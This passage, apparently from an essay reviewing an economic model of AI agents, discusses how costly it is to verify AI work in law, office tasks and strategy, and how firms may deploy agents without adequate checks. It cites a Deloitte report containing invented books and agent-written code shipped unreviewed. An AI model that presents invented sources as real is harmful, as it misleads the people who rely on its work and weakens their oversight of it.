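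Checking has become faster or less expensive in several of the seven kinds of work. Highlighting the relevant passages let law students review debt cases about a quarter faster, and AI cut the cost of strengthening a benchmark's tests from $80 to about $5 per problem. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should get easier as the tools improve. That applies to a lot of legal and office work, but not to strategy. A company that enters Germany has to wait years for the result because building a business takes that long, and an expert who reads faster can't shorten the wait.

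In the model, unverified work also adds nothing to output. This is too pessimistic for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time at a task where mistakes do little harm. Each task in the model is also either verifiable or unverifiable, although most of the seven kinds of work have parts of both. For example, a firm can confirm every citation in a consulting report without knowing whether the advice is good.

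The prediction that firms will use agents without adequate checks is more convincing. Deloitte delivered a report that cited invented books, and Murray writes that when developers can't review all the code their agents produce, it often ships anyway. These examples don't show how common this is, though. Better liability rules may not be enough to stop it, since tougher court sanctions haven't stopped American lawyers from filing invented citations. Liability probably works better when checking is quick and free, as it is for Canadian lawyers who use CanLII.
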